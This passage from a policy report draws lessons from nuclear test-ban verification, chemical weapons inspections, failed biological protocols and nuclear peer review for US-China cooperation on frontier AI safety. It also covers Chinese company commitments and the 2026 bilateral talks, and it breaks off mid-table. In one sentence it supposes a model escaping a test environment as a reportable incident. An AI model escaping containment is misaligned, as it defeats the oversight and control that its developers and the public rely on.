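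In February 1990 the US government stopped alleging "likely" violations and said only that past evidence had suggested some. The United States and the Soviet Union signed new verification protocols that June. These allowed on-site measurement of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons, as well as seismic monitoring from inside the testing country. The US Senate consented unanimously on 25 September. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test a month later, so there was very little left to verify under the protocols.

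The governments kept the official yields secret, and Washington refused to release the Soviet data even though Moscow had reportedly agreed, so outsiders needed another way to judge Soviet honesty. When Soviet scientists published yields for some older tests in 1989, Sykes compared them with a line fitted to explosions elsewhere in the world, and the figures for large tests agreed closely. The Soviet figures became believable because outsiders could check them against evidence Moscow did not control.

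### How much the private project caused

Von Hippel and colleagues credit the 1986 project with reviving support for a test ban in Congress. All four authors took part in the events they describe, but the timing of the House vote supports their account. The project also gave Velikhov a concrete proposal to take to a divided leadership, with foreign scientists ready to travel within weeks. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, call it one of the brightest episodes in Russian geophysics. They describe unreliable monitoring as both a cause of distrust and an excuse for delay.

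Better data should have brought agreement closer if distrust was the main problem, but if monitoring was mostly an excuse, the data would have mattered only once the excuse became embarrassing. Van der Vink and Paine argue that it was mostly an excuse, and that the main obstacle was that successive American administrations wanted to keep testing. Paine worked for the NRDC and van der Vink for the university consortium that installed the later stations, so they had reasons to defend seismology. Their best evidence concerns a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, which the US proposed in 1979. The Soviet government accepted a few months later, but by then the US government had decided that it could not supply the equipment, because of export controls imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

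Geology alone can't explain the timing either. American scientists had demonstrated the difference between the sites in the early 1970s, long before the NRDC put seismometers in Kazakhstan. The dispute faded only after the governments ran their own experiment, using a method that most of the private scientists thought unnecessary. Gorbachev's wish for better relations probably mattered more than any single recording. Most likely, the private project made Soviet openness visible sooner and the treaty harder for Reagan to ignore, but was not enough to produce the 1990 agreement.

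In 1987 the same people also took members of Congress and journalists to a Siberian radar whose location violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and within about three years the Soviet government had begun to demolish it. Columbia University's *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* (2026) presents the early cooperation as an important basis for the later deal that turned 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel. That claim is harder to test, because the Soviet Union's collapse gave both sides other urgent reasons to make the deal.

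### Twenty years of rehearsal for a global ban

A slower, less famous effort had begun in Geneva in 1976, when the international disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could jointly monitor a ban on all nuclear tests, though no such ban was close. The group's members came from rival blocs, but they could keep working when political talks stalled because their mandate was limited to technical questions. Frode Ringdal, who made the yield estimates with Marshall, served as its scientific secretary.

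The group tested its ideas on real earthquakes. In a 1984 trial, 37 countries exchanged basic measurements, such as the times at which seismic waves arrived. A second trial, in 1991, added the full recordings. The third began in January 1995, with a prototype data centre near Washington, while diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so they could discuss a network that already existed in outline. When the treaty opened for signature in September 1996, its monitoring system built on that work and added sensors for sound waves and radioactive traces.

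The network detected all six North Korean tests while still incomplete. Yet the treaty has never come into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Von Hippel and colleagues counted 178 ratifications in February 2025, with the US and eight other required countries missing. They also note that only India, Pakistan and North Korea had tested since 1996, which suggests that the treaty influences states that are not legally bound by it. But the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it enters into force.

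### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

The closest precedent for cooperation with China ended badly. In the mid-1990s the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, began a programme of exchanges with Chinese nuclear scientists. The scientists worked on arms control verification and on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, and avoided weapon design. In 1998 they jointly demonstrated equipment for this work in Beijing.

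The next year a U.S. House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report alleging that China had stolen information about the most advanced American warheads. The Chinese government denied it. The laboratories' exchanges with China stopped. Federal prosecutors brought 59 charges against Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist born in Taiwan, and held him in solitary confinement for nine months. They never charged him with espionage, and they dropped all but one count when he pleaded guilty to mishandling secret data.

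The best-known alleged theft, of information about the W-88 warhead, was thought to have happened before the formal programme began. The exchanges ended anyway, because contact with Chinese weapons scientists had become politically indefensible. Limited cooperation on nuclear security resumed later, and the two countries opened a training centre in Beijing in 2016.

American AI labs would face the same danger if their staff worked with Chinese counterparts. US agencies already accuse Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's outputs. That dispute could end a joint project even if the project leaked no secrets. A written record of what each side may share, agreed with security officials beforehand, would make a project easier to defend, although it might not have saved the laboratories' programme in 1999.

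### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, known as safeguards, show how a limited system can grow. In the early 1960s they covered particular reactors or shipments of material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In practice inspectors concentrated on the material that states declared. They compared the books with what they could measure:

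unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 30 and ends with 109 is missing one kilogram. The Agency considers 8 kilograms roughly enough for a first bomb.

Accurate records of declared nuclear material could not reveal material that a government had never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, some of it at Tuwaitha, a site they had regularly visited. The Agency first made fuller use of powers it already had, such as the right to ask for special inspections. It also tested new techniques in countries that volunteered, including Australia and Sweden. One technique used swabs to pick up microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

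In 1997 the Agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which requires a state to declare far more, including its uranium mines, its nuclear research and the factories that make key equipment. Inspectors can also visit places outside the declared plants at short notice. More than 140 states have since brought such a protocol into force. Each state must agree to it separately. Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

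The volunteers' trials are a good model for labs because they gave the board evidence about cost and intrusiveness before any state had to accept the new methods. But the trials followed a scandal over Iraq that embarrassed governments, and governments probably would not have granted those powers without it. The Hugging Face break-in has not had a comparable effect on them so far.

Even nuclear accounting is imperfect. If a large plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its managers could lose track of 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors use seals, cameras and sampling to make up for this.

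AI work is much harder to count than nuclear material. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, but the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as algorithms improve. Chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium because inspectors can count them, but the same chip can do both permitted and prohibited work.

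### When groundwork helped

Groundwork helped most where the dispute was narrow. The size of an explosion is a number, and both sides could accept the physics used to calculate it. Whether a lab is safe has no numerical answer, but whether a training run exceeded 10²⁵ operations is closer to a question of measurement, if the two sides have agreed on what counts towards the total.

Cooperation also survived more easily when the evidence revealed little sensitive information. A seismogram shows the size of an explosion but almost nothing about how to build the bomb. In contrast, the results of a cyberattack test, or a record of how a lab trained its best model, could be valuable to the people checking them. This is a reason to start with published models and harmless tasks, even though they are not what governments worry about most.

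The work needs a powerful defender in each country when it becomes awkward. Velikhov could appeal to Gorbachev, and the American scientists had allies in Congress. In 1999, no one powerful enough defended the laboratories' contacts with China. Governments must also be ready to take over through official talks, because a private group can demonstrate a method but cannot promise access to a test site or commit a government to accept the result.

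American and Chinese testers could copy the Joint Verification Experiment fairly easily. Each side could examine the same openly available model with its own methods, then exchange results and work out why they differed. If one side's test routinely gave higher danger scores, both would learn this before either used the test to make an accusation. The exercise would calibrate their tests but would not verify anything about an unreleased model. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also looks for lessons in past cooperation and discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust.

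The seismologists had an advantage that AI researchers lack, because rock carried waves in much the same way in 1996 as in 1976. Their two decades of trials were therefore still useful when the diplomats were ready. An AI test calibrated this year may be too easy for next year's models, so the two sides would have to keep recalibrating their tests together, even during disputes.

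## How did industry's conduct affect chemical, biological and nuclear safety agreements?

Companies own most chemical plants and drug factories and many power reactors, so inspecting them means entering private property, as it would with AI labs. In the dispute over nuclear tests, governments owned the bombs and could open their own test sites. The chemical industry helped governments write a chemical weapons treaty that includes inspections. American drug companies resisted similar inspections for biological weapons, and governments never adopted them. Nuclear operators began inspecting one another after two accidents, and their reviews were more thorough than anything in the treaties of the same period.

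### Why chemical companies wanted inspections

Some American chemical companies made poison gas in the First World War and then lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans its use. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, traces the industry's later support for arms control to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could ruin their image. In 1978 their main trade association began to support a global ban. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose, and they preferred to help write a treaty rather than have one imposed on them.

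A chemical weapons ban would require inspections of civilian plants, because most of the weapons' ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink, turns into mustard agent in a single step. *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history from India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (NACWC), dates the start of the chemical industry's active role in the negotiations to 1986. In September 1989, diplomats met in Canberra with representatives of about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity. An industry forum then advised the negotiators regularly in Geneva.

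In June 1991 the chemical industry asked for more inspections than governments had planned. The draft treaty covered plants that made certain listed chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The trade associations proposed random inspections of any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, which would spread the burden to competitors elsewhere. The negotiators accepted only part of this proposal. The US government at first liked the idea but backed away when it realised that inspectors might reach sensitive military sites, and some developing countries wanted to shield their young industries.

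The companies' motives were largely commercial. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2008 paper from the chemical industry's world council (ICCA), argues that controls should apply everywhere so that they do not distort competition. The treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, so American exporters would have lost sales if the Senate had rejected it. AI labs might back a treaty for the same reason, but only if staying out of it were costly.

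### Trial inspections in working factories

In 1988 negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body negotiating the treaty, suggested that countries try out the draft rules at home. Two of the resulting reports (Conference on Disarmament, 1989) show how a company can open its plant without revealing its methods.

On 9 February 1989 five West German inspectors spent a day at a plant that made about 30 products, one of which was on the draft treaty's list. They had visited two weeks earlier to agree on what they would see. The company covered the names of its customers and suppliers but showed which countries it had sold to. It excluded process temperatures, pressures and additives from the inspection. The inspectors read production and sales records, which then stayed locked up at the plant. They compared the raw material the plant had bought with what it had made, using standard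 yields from the scientific literature, and the quantities matched the company's declaration.

The inspectors also mixed their samples and tested the mixture for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds. The plant's declared chemicals contained none of these, so a positive result could have pointed to a banned substance. A negative result was reassuring without revealing how the company made its product.

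The French trial in March was harder for the inspectors because the plant had diverted a small amount of a chemical to see whether they would notice, which they did. Three inspectors worked for two days, writing in notebooks with numbered pages that the plant collected each evening. The plant lost no production, but its supervisors spent the equivalent of three months of a manager's time preparing for and hosting the trial. The laboratory was too busy to analyse samples from the plant in time, so the inspectors had to use air samples instead.

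One planted diversion doesn't show how often inspectors would catch a real one, and both companies had helped to plan the exercise. The German report warned that its paper checks would be less convincing at a small firm. A large company's records can be checked against one another in so many places that they are hard to falsify consistently. The trials did expose practical problems, such as slow laboratories, while negotiators could still change the treaty text. *Industry strongly supports CWC*, a briefing from the later American debate on ratification, says that manufacturers also tested the reporting and inspection procedures independently.

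### Managed access

A routine visit checks what a plant has declared. The negotiators also wanted challenge inspections, in which one country could demand that inspectors visit any site in another at short notice. These might take inspectors into nuclear weapons stores or secret laboratories. The negotiators therefore agreed on managed access, which lets inspectors enter a sensitive site but allows the host to hide anything unrelated to the treaty.

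Britain worked out much of the method in six practice inspections, which Cooper (1990), technical adviser to the British delegation, described in *Inspections on Request*. In the early ones, hosts argued over opening every door. Inspectors who got into a building sometimes found it empty, which made them more suspicious and more demanding. The British then tried what they called random selective access. At an air force base that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose any 20 per cent of the bunkers. Staff covered sensitive features before the inspectors went in, and the inspectors checked that nobody carried anything out. At a nuclear weapons factory, the hosts divided a building into about 40 zones and made the same offer. Even an inspector who was a nuclear scientist could not work out what the building was for.

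Cooper argued that a free choice practically ruled out hidden chemical weapons, because the hosts could not predict where the inspectors would go. That depends on how much there is to hide. If inspectors choose 8 of 40 zones at random, their chances are:

| Zones that contain something banned | Chance that inspectors choose at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 92% |

The method would probably expose a large stockpile but would miss a single hidden room four times out of five. Hosts who hid something would still risk being caught, and repeated visits would raise that risk. Similarly, inspectors who could sample only some of an AI data centre's records would have a much better chance of finding a training run that lasted months than a short one.

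The Office of Technology Assessment notes that American negotiators often stressed trade secrets, although protecting military information was a much greater problem in the talks than protecting them. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, thought the IAEA had kept secrets well but warned that such strict confidentiality could weaken public trust in a treaty.

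### The chemical treaty in practice

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. It lets a host cover equipment, log off computers and use random selective access during a challenge inspection. It also limits the frequency and length of routine inspections. A plant making chemicals in the middle of the treaty's three risk categories gets 48 hours' notice and at most two inspections a year, each lasting up to 96 hours.

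The treaty met opposition in Washington despite the chemical industry's support. At a 1997 hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, opponents warned of unconstitutional searches and industrial espionage. One witness led a business lobby, the United States Business and Industrial Council. But only about 140 companies were likely to face routine inspections and the fuller reporting rules, and many belonged to the association that backed the treaty. Their support made it harder for opponents to claim to speak for business as a whole, and the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

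The US government then failed to keep some of its own obligations. Smithson reported in *Still Rudderless*, an assessment of the treaty's first two years, that the United States had not declared its industrial sites by June 1999, when inspectors had carried out 120 inspections of commercial plants. China, France, Germany and Italy were among the countries that threatened to stop inspections at home until it did. American companies had spent two decades preparing for this system, but their government nearly undermined it by being slow to pass a law and issue regulations.

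Industrial inspections have since become routine, and the treaty's inspectors completed their 3,000th in August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015). The industry council said in 2008 that no major problem had arisen over confidential information, which is persuasive because its members would have had good reason to complain if one had. The inspections have been a weaker test of whether the treaty can detect cheating by a determined government. The best-known violations, such as Syria's use of chemical weapons, came from state programmes, and no country has ever requested a challenge inspection.

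### Biological declarations that many states never filed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing or possessing biological weapons but provides for no inspections. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year as a confidence-building measure, and they revised the forms in 1991 and 2011. The forms cover unusual outbreaks of disease, high-security laboratories, defence research and vaccine factories, among other things. The commitment is political, and members face no penalty for failing to file.

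Participation was poor from the start. Between 1987 and 1995, only 70 of the 139 members filed at all, and 11 filed every year. Around 2010, annual participation was still just over 40 per cent. Some countries have filed much more consistently. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China has filed every year since 1989.

Even a full set of declarations would have proved little without a way to check them. The Soviet Union filed its declarations while running an enormous secret weapons programme. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also identifies doubts about accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access to many of the declaration forms. Shorter forms might persuade more countries to take part, but CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings, asks whether the information would be as valuable.

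Optional AI transparency reports could go the same way if nobody checks them.

### The protocol that collapsed in 2001

In 1995, partly inspired by the chemical treaty, governments began negotiating a binding protocol. The chairman's draft of March 2001 called for compulsory declarations, visits to randomly chosen sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in July, saying it would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. That December, American officials proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the convention's review conference broke up without agreement.

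The American drug industry had campaigned against routine visits, although it would accept investigations when there was evidence of a violation. Its trade association had supported the chemical treaty, so it did not oppose all inspections. But drug companies had more to lose from biological inspections, because a visitor could steal a few cells of a valuable microbe and grow more, while a chemical sample does not reproduce. Russian experts had visited Pfizer sites in the US in 1994 under a separate agreement, so American companies already had some idea of what foreign inspectors might ask to see.

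Inspectors would also have learned less at a biological site than they do at a chemical plant. The same tank can grow a vaccine strain one week and a weapon the next, and workers can clean it in between. A small hidden sample is enough to restart production. Supporters of the protocol replied that visits would still make cheating riskier and more expensive. Britain and other countries had held trial visits, but these did not persuade American companies or officials.

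The industry's resistance probably mattered less than the government's objections. The US was running secret biodefence projects that it did not want foreigners to see, and the new Bush administration was sceptical of arms control treaties. The drug companies made refusal easier, since no major American industry was pressing for the treaty as chemical manufacturers had for the chemical weapons treaty. A working group is again looking for ways to strengthen the convention. Its mandate, reproduced by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, includes "possible legally binding measures".

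### Nuclear operators inspect one another

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments, and about half the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open in much the same way at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor from the same manufacturer. The staff recovered in time, but nobody made sure that other operators learned from the incident.

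By the end of 1979, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and share such lessons. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other plants, visit each plant about every two years. They watch staff at work, interview them and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings, but it has discussed them at private meetings of the utilities' chief executives, so the executives know which of their peers run the lowest-rated plants.

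A bad rating also costs a utility money, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers ratings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can go further and shut a reactor down. At Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania, peer pressure had little effect until the NRC acted. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the utility's board, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

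Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the US over the next two decades. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and utilities earned more when their reactors kept running.

The system's secrecy makes its contribution hard to judge. Engineers may speak more freely to colleagues who won't publish what they say, but residents near a plant cannot find out how INPO rates it. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had sued for them. It reasoned that INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily and would not normally have made them public. Peer reviewers can also miss serious damage. By 2002 acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football into the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed in time.

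The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 persuaded operators elsewhere to copy the Americans. In May 1989, before the Cold War ended, Soviet and Western operators met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Like INPO, WANO carries out confidential peer reviews, but it had less power. No common insurer or regulator backed it, and it visited plants less often.

WANO's limits became obvious in March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. Its reviews had concentrated on how well people ran their plants, and paid much less attention to whether a plant's design could withstand a disaster or its staff could cope with a severe accident. Fukushima Daiichi's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres, far above the site's defences, but had not strengthened them. TEPCO had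 also admitted in 2002 to falsifying safety records, so WANO and the Japanese regulator had reason to be wary of it. After the disaster, WANO widened its reviews and made them more frequent.

### The nuclear conventions of 1986 and 1994

The Soviet government said nothing in public about Chernobyl until after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the early-notification convention, under which a state must report the time, place and nature of an accident that could significantly affect other countries. The negotiators finished quickly partly because the IAEA had in 1985 published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents, and much of the text was ready. This is the clearest nuclear case of voluntary rules turning into a treaty, though governments had shown little interest in binding rules before the accident.

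The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety applies peer review to governments. Each member reports on the safety of its civilian reactors, and the others question it at meetings held about every three years. Members must keep their regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear power, but the convention has no inspectors and no penalties. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required safety upgrades at existing plants. The US and others opposed it, and in 2015 the members settled for a declaration that isn't legally binding.

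Industry practice and the conventions developed side by side. INPO had existed for seven years before governments agreed even to notify one another of accidents. Neither convention makes WANO's reviews compulsory or opens them to foreign governments. Better-run plants made accidents less likely but gave governments little new evidence about their neighbours.

### How AI compares

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
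|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Companies prepare for visits; governments fund the inspectors | Governments compile declarations; companies would have hosted visits | Operators fund peer review and repairs | Labs and donors fund most outside review |
| Can secrets be protected? | Yes, as trials and later practice showed | American companies and officials thought not | Yes, at the public's expense | Partly, with heavy redactions |
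| Does a state stand behind the rules? | Yes, through national laws and a treaty | Barely, since nobody penalises a missing declaration | Strongly in the US, unevenly elsewhere | In the EU and some US states; the Accord is voluntary |
| Which came first? | Trials, then the treaty | The treaty, then voluntary declarations, then a failed protocol | INPO, the 1986 convention, WANO, then the 1994 convention | Voluntary practice, with no binding agreement on safety between the US and China |

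AI's secrets are most like biology's, because stolen model weights are as easy to copy as a stolen microbe is to grow. Evidence about AI is also harder to interpret than a chemical sample. A chemist can usually tell whether a sample contains nerve agent, but Scholefield and colleagues note that AI evaluation is still generally considered an immature science.

AI is more like nuclear power because there are few labs and an accident at one could damage them all. But most American utilities in 1979 served separate regions and lost nothing by helping one another. AI labs compete for the same customers, so a lab might gain from a rival's accident, and a detailed peer review could show competitors how to catch up. American labs also have no federal regulator that can close them as the NRC can close a reactor. Without such a regulator, a confidential bad rating from the planned Standards Authority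 may change as little as INPO's early criticism did at Peach Bottom.

The chemical case is the most encouraging, because companies accepted multinational inspection teams that could include people from rival countries. Governments were already negotiating a text, and the companies' trial inspections tested its clauses. AI labs have no such draft to test, but they could still agree on a trial protocol and ask outsiders to find a planted violation, such as an undeclared training run hidden among a data centre's records. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a digital counterpart to managed access, in which checks run inside a data centre that both sides have verified and confidential information stays protected. They think rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

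Companies' willingness to be inspected may not be enough, though. Concern for the American government's own secrets narrowed the chemical inspections and contributed to the failure of the biological protocol. AI labs now sell models to military and intelligence agencies, so a lab willing to show an inspector its commercial work may not be allowed to show its government work.

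## Would Chinese developers and the Chinese government accept common standards?

Chinese AI companies have signed safety promises that resemble the American ones, and their government says it wants shared rules. Both would probably accept many of the same tests and reporting forms if a Chinese or international body issued them. A standard written by three American labs would meet more resistance, because Beijing suspects that American safety proposals are partly meant to keep China behind.

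### What Chinese companies have promised

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit in May 2024. The organisers had approached others, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, thought their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest. MiniMax and 01.AI signed in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), so three of the 20 signatories are Chinese. A month later, METR found that twelve companies had published safety policies, but none of the three Chinese signatories was among them.

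Many more companies, 17 in all, endorsed the commitments that the China AI Industry Alliance published in December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that promotes and tracks AI safety work. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. The alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) cover risk-management teams, model testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, transparency and safety research. The Carnegie Endowment saw distinctive similarities to the Seoul text. But the alliance's commitments appear to include no equivalent of Seoul's most demanding promise, to hold back models that are too risky.

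| Commitments | Chinese companies | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 2024–25 | 3 | No published framework by March 2025 |
| AI Industry Alliance, December 2024 | 17 | Some companies published accounts of their compliance in July 2025 |
| Alliance commitments on AI agents | 13 | Alliance collects best practices and runs security tests |

Observers disagree about how well the companies have kept their commitments. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 article in AI Frontiers, concluded that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments and noted that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the alliance's commitments. A reader objected on the magazine's site that the second round was only a plan for future work, so companies had nothing to sign yet, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they had carried out the first round. This objection weakens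 the case against DeepSeek but doesn't answer the complaint about Seoul. The companies also wrote those disclosures themselves, so a foreign government would still want someone to check them.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, worked with Concordia AI to publish the closest Chinese equivalent to an American lab's safety framework, along with results from tests for severe risks. Chinese researchers therefore know the methods and can publish their findings. But the institute is not one of the companies that worry US officials, and its framework doesn't commit those companies to anything.

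Companies can also register for safety assessments by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that serves as the alliance's secretariat. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes CAICT's invitation for this year's first batch. If CAICT tests every registrant the same way, its results could be easier to compare than the reports American labs write about themselves.

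### What "voluntary" means in China

American labs can loosen voluntary commitments if they accept some bad publicity, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done. The state is usually more closely involved when a Chinese company makes such a commitment. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In July 2025 it released an expanded version of the commitments, with new passages on frontier risks and international cooperation, at a meeting where an official from the state planning agency's innovation centre spoke. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reported that CAICT planned to follow up through company disclosures and testing.

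Sometimes the pressure is more direct, because a company under investigation has little freedom to refuse a commitment. In December 2025 eight platform companies, including JD.com and Meituan, signed a pledge on responsible AI with Beijing's consumer association. MLex's *Chinese platforms sign first responsible-AI pledge after probe flags oversight gaps* (2025) reports that they signed after a three-month investigation raised concerns about undisclosed AI-generated presenters and misleading marketing.

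Rules from July 2023 also require anyone who offers a chatbot or image generator to the public to register it with the government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024 and compared the process to licensing. The tests for registration focus on content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, so a model could pass them and still help a user break into a power station.

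Other Chinese rules come closer to what American labs are negotiating among themselves:

- The AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in September 2024 by the standards committee TC260 and revised a year later, warns that people could lose control of advanced systems. It is guidance, not law.
- Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure.
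- TC260 has made the safety of AI agents one of six priorities for 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a plan for eight new standards, six of them due in the next year or two, that would cover security testing and systems in which several agents work together.
- On 3 November 2026 the economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

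The four-hour deadline is far shorter than New York's 72 hours or California's 15 days, but it concerns damage to networks and data. It would cover a company whose systems an AI agent had broken into, though less clearly a lab whose model had escaped a test environment without harming anyone. The November announcement might fill that gap, but it was a statement of intent, and the legislation could again be mostly about content.

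Chinese priorities differ from those of the American labs. Participants at this year's World AI Conference in Shanghai told the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) adds that regulators still focus on information security and political content rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control. A major state-affiliated think tank has acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Cyberattacks are therefore a more promising subject for a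 common test than loss of control.

Enforcement is also uneven. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how treaties might fail in China, cites a finding that the two leading AI regulators enforce rules in campaigns that are "selective and uneven" and follow the priorities of the state or party. The essay contrasts this with China's civil nuclear industry, which has a good record by most accounts and whose regulators, though also not independent, have built up competence, transparency and oversight.

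Outsiders therefore learn less about the lab, and more about what officials currently want, from a Chinese lab's promise than from an American lab's. An agreement could be easier to carry out as a result, since Beijing can order every major developer to adopt a reporting form. But the companies' good conduct is poor evidence of what would happen if the government changed its mind.

### Government talks since 2024

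American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued separate accounts of the meeting and no joint plan. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. No second round followed while Joe Biden was president, although he and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

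Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a new AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials supported talks partly because Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials almost certainly knew of this motive, but their foreign ministry still said in July that it was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*, 2026).

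On 20 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a channel for communication, not as anything like a treaty. The American side had also reportedly intended to ask labs in both countries to share information about threats. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentioned a dialogue on AI but not the proposal.

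Beijing accepted within the week, and after Xi's state visit to Washington both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) sets the two announcements side by side. They match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated the text. The main difference is that the American version uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and the Chinese version uses "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the new term. If they did, the Chinese government dropped it within a day. That is harmless in a press statement, but a similar disagreement over the word "incident" would matter.

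The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as Wu reported.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides next to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the official talks have come to discussing company standards. American labs hold most of the country's expertise in such tests, so Washington would need their help to have much to exchange.

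Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep the technology under human control. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, so for now Bessent's account is the only basis for judging the exact scope of the military understanding. The leaders expect to meet a fourth time this year at the G20 summit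 in Miami in mid-December.

### An alert system without a trigger

The two governments have agreed on an incident channel but have said very little publicly about how it would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reviewed the public statements two days before the Shenzhen meeting.

| Term | Public position in mid-November | What a working channel would need |
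|---|---|---|
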